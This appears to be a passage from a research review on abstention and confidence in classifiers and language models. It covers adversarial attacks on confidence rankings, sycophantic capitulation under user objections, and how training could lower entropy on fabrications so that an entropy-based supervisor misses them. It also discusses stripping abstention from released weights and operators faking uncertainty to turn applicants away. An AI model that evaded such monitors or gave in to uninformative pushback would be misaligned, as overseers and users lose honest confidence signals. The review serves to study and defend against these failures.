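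Monte Carlo dropout helped a little when the attacker had no access to the network. When the attacker had access, one classifier's average error reached 62% with or without dropout. It also reached 62% when the confidence score was the variation between dropout runs, which is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty.

Training on attacked images cut one classifier's average error from 29.2% to 14.5% under the smaller changes, but gave no benefit under the larger ones. Galil and El-Yaniv see no significant gain from this training, which understates its effect.

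### A built-in reject option under the same attack

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a classifier with abstention in its structure. It has a separate output that decides whether to withhold each answer, and it learns to use this output while it learns to classify. They ran the same attack on ordinary networks with the same backbone (the main body of the network) and training images, which allows a direct comparison between a built-in method and plain softmax confidence:

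| Backbone | Source of confidence | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Softmax | 0.65% | 17.5% |
| ResNet18 | SelectiveNet's reject output | 0.50% | 15.0% |
| VGG16 | Softmax | 0.85% | 13.4% |
| VGG16 | SelectiveNet's reject output | 0.75% | 12.2% |

SelectiveNet kept a small advantage, but its ranking was still far worse than a random one, which would give 5% to 7%. In all four cases in this table, the attack targeted the softmax probabilities. This damaged SelectiveNet's ranking more than attacking the reject output itself did, probably because both outputs depend on the same hidden states.

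SelectiveNet is trained for a particular coverage, so its error rate at that coverage is a fairer measure of its performance. The ResNet18 version answered 64.8% of the images, and the attack raised the error rate among those answers from 0.12% to 7.96%. The model misclassified 5.17% of all images, so the highest possible error rate at this coverage was 7.98%. This means it answered nearly all the images it misclassified instead of abstaining.

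This comparison is valuable because it uses the same backbone and attack throughout, but it covers only one built-in design on one collection of small images. It also omits added methods such as temperature scaling.

The image studies show that representing uncertainty doesn't automatically make a network robust, but they don't show how vulnerable language models are. An attacker can change thousands of pixels imperceptibly, whereas replacing a word is visible and may change the meaning of a question. However, language models follow instructions, so an innocent sentence can also change their behavior. For example, a request for a short reply undid most of the abstention that Moon had trained into one model.

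### When a user objects

Suppose a model gives an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, and the user replies, "That's wrong." Whether the model should become less confident depends on what the objection reveals. If users dispute 60% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones, the probability that the answer is right falls to

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28

If a user's objection makes an answer much less likely to be correct, an honest model should withdraw the answer or express serious doubt. But if the user would have disputed any answer, the objection contains no information, and an answer that had a 70% chance of being correct still has that chance. A model that gives in in both cases is treating disagreement itself as evidence.

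A test of conversational pressure has to dispute right and wrong answers equally often, and the model needs some reason to know that the objections don't indicate whether an answer is right. The tester can then measure separately whether the answer changes, whether confidence still matches accuracy, and whether right answers still get higher confidence than wrong ones. If a calibrated model lowers every confidence by 20 percentage points, it becomes miscalibrated but still ranks its answers as well as before. If it instead apologizes and drops to the same low confidence every time, it loses the ranking as well as the calibration.

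Post-training on human preferences could make this problem worse by encouraging sycophancy. Calibration rewards such as RLCR don't necessarily prevent it, because RLCR was trained and tested on questions without a user disputing the model's answers. A low ECE on such questions doesn't show that the model's confidence will hold up when a user disagrees.

A user who insists on an answer applies a different kind of pressure. A request for a best guess legitimately lowers the threshold for answering, and a model can comply honestly if it says that it is guessing. The danger is that it will guess without saying so. Hintsanen's test of an abstention instruction included only ten questions with pressure to answer, too few to show how often this happens.

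A threshold applied outside the model has an advantage under pressure because a user can't argue with it. Moon's version runs its check in a new conversation, so the model judges the answer without seeing the user's objections. If the program passed the whole conversation to the model, the pressure could influence the confidence score too. Using a new conversation wouldn't help if the question itself were worded misleadingly.

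### Can training separate entropy from correctness?

Training can also put pressure on the signals a supervisor relies on. Mason and Anand prefer entropy to stated confidence because a model can learn to write "I'm certain" about anything, whereas its entropy is a by-product of the calculation that chooses its words. They argue that under standard training a model can't tune its entropy without affecting correctness. They leave open whether training aimed directly at entropy could change it without affecting correctness.

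In principle, it is easy to change a model's entropy without changing its answers. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83. Multiplying the logits by three gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, and the entropy falls to 0.21. The most probable token stays the same, so a model that always chooses it would give the same answers. Scaling every logit this way would ruin calibration, but entropy might still rank answers by reliability fairly well, because it would fall on almost all of them. Hiding fabrications would require lowering entropy more for them than for facts.

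A developer who rewarded low entropy directly could well produce that result. In the earlier example, the invented chemist Mara Velt has two equally likely birthplaces. An even split between them has a pretraining loss of 0.69, while a 98% to 2% split has an average loss of 1.97, so pretraining penalizes false certainty. A reward for correct answers does not, because a model that always says "Haiti" is right half the time, and so is one that chooses between the two countries at random. Since both earn the same reward on average, even a small bonus for low entropy would favor certainty.

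The bonus would have the most effect where the model knew least, since its entropy on facts it knows well is already close to zero. It would therefore tend to erase the difference between facts and guesses that a supervisor hopes to detect.

A developer could also create this pressure by accident. Suppose a supervisor checks only the answers with the highest entropy and penalizes any fabrications among them, so fabrications with low entropy go unpenalized. Training the model on these penalties would push it toward fabricating more decisively. Mason and Anand avoided this in their experiments by measuring entropy without training on it. They suggest, more generally, that a verification signal should come from a channel that a model can't improve by doing better at its main task.

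Entropy still carries useful information in many post-trained models. Mason and Anand tested five models through commercial services, in addition to the four in their main experiment, including one with 671 billion weights. Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.88. But standard training doesn't guarantee this. Ordinary rewards for correct answers left Qwen3-8B almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong.

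Scientist AI would exclude rewards of this kind, but Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has adversarially curated its training observations. Their argument therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can choose what it learns from.

### What happens when someone else has the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further or change the program that runs it. Advocates of built-in honesty worry that later training can remove added behavior, but a separate component may be easier to remove than a learned behavior. Without any training, someone can restore the original router by setting Variational Routing's correction and noise to zero, or change the program so that it ignores a reject output or never selects the "I don't know" token.

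When abstention is spread through all of a model's weights, no single component can be switched off to remove it. Fine-tuning can still weaken it, and only experiments can show whether it lasts longer than a separate component. The IDK-tuning and SYNTH studies did not settle this even for ordinary fine-tuning.

A component might be harder to remove if the model had depended on it since the start of pretraining, because removing it would also damage the model's other abilities. Li and Wicker added their router to finished models, so it lacks this protection. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task measures only accidental loss of abstention. A useful test of deliberate removal would be to give several teams the same models and computing power and ask them to eliminate abstention while preserving accuracy. The number of training examples they needed and the accuracy the models lost would measure how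 firmly each method is built in.

### Feigned doubt

Galil and El-Yaniv imagine an attacker who ruins a lender by making its model confident about customers who will default. An operator can also misuse abstention by making its own model report too little confidence. For example, a lender's model might predict repayment accurately for everyone but report low confidence for applicants from one district, and the lender could then turn them away because the model was "uncertain".

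Calibration can reveal this. If the model reports 60% confidence for these applicants but is right about 95% of them, it is underconfident by 35 percentage points. But the overall ECE could easily hide the gap. If the district supplied 20 of 1,000 applicants, the gap would add at most 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007 to the total. An auditor has to examine the district separately, using cases with known outcomes, and check the direction of the error as well as its size. A high abstention rate alone is not proof, because the district's applications might be harder to judge.

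The auditor also needs to know that the lender uses the audited model and that the model's confidence scores are genuine. Cryptographic records or secure hardware could help to establish this without publishing the weights. But Mason and Anand point out that these methods guarantee it only if the system's owner agrees to attach them to the model's internal signals and release the results. They add that providers have become less willing to release even token probabilities, which leaves outsiders with only the model's text.

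An auditor could require a chatbot to give a best guess after every "I don't know", as Zong and colleagues did when they tested I-CALM. If 95% of the guesses in one category were right, the model's abstentions in that category would be hard to justify. An operator who expected this check could also train the model to guess badly, so a low score wouldn't prove that the model was actually uncertain.
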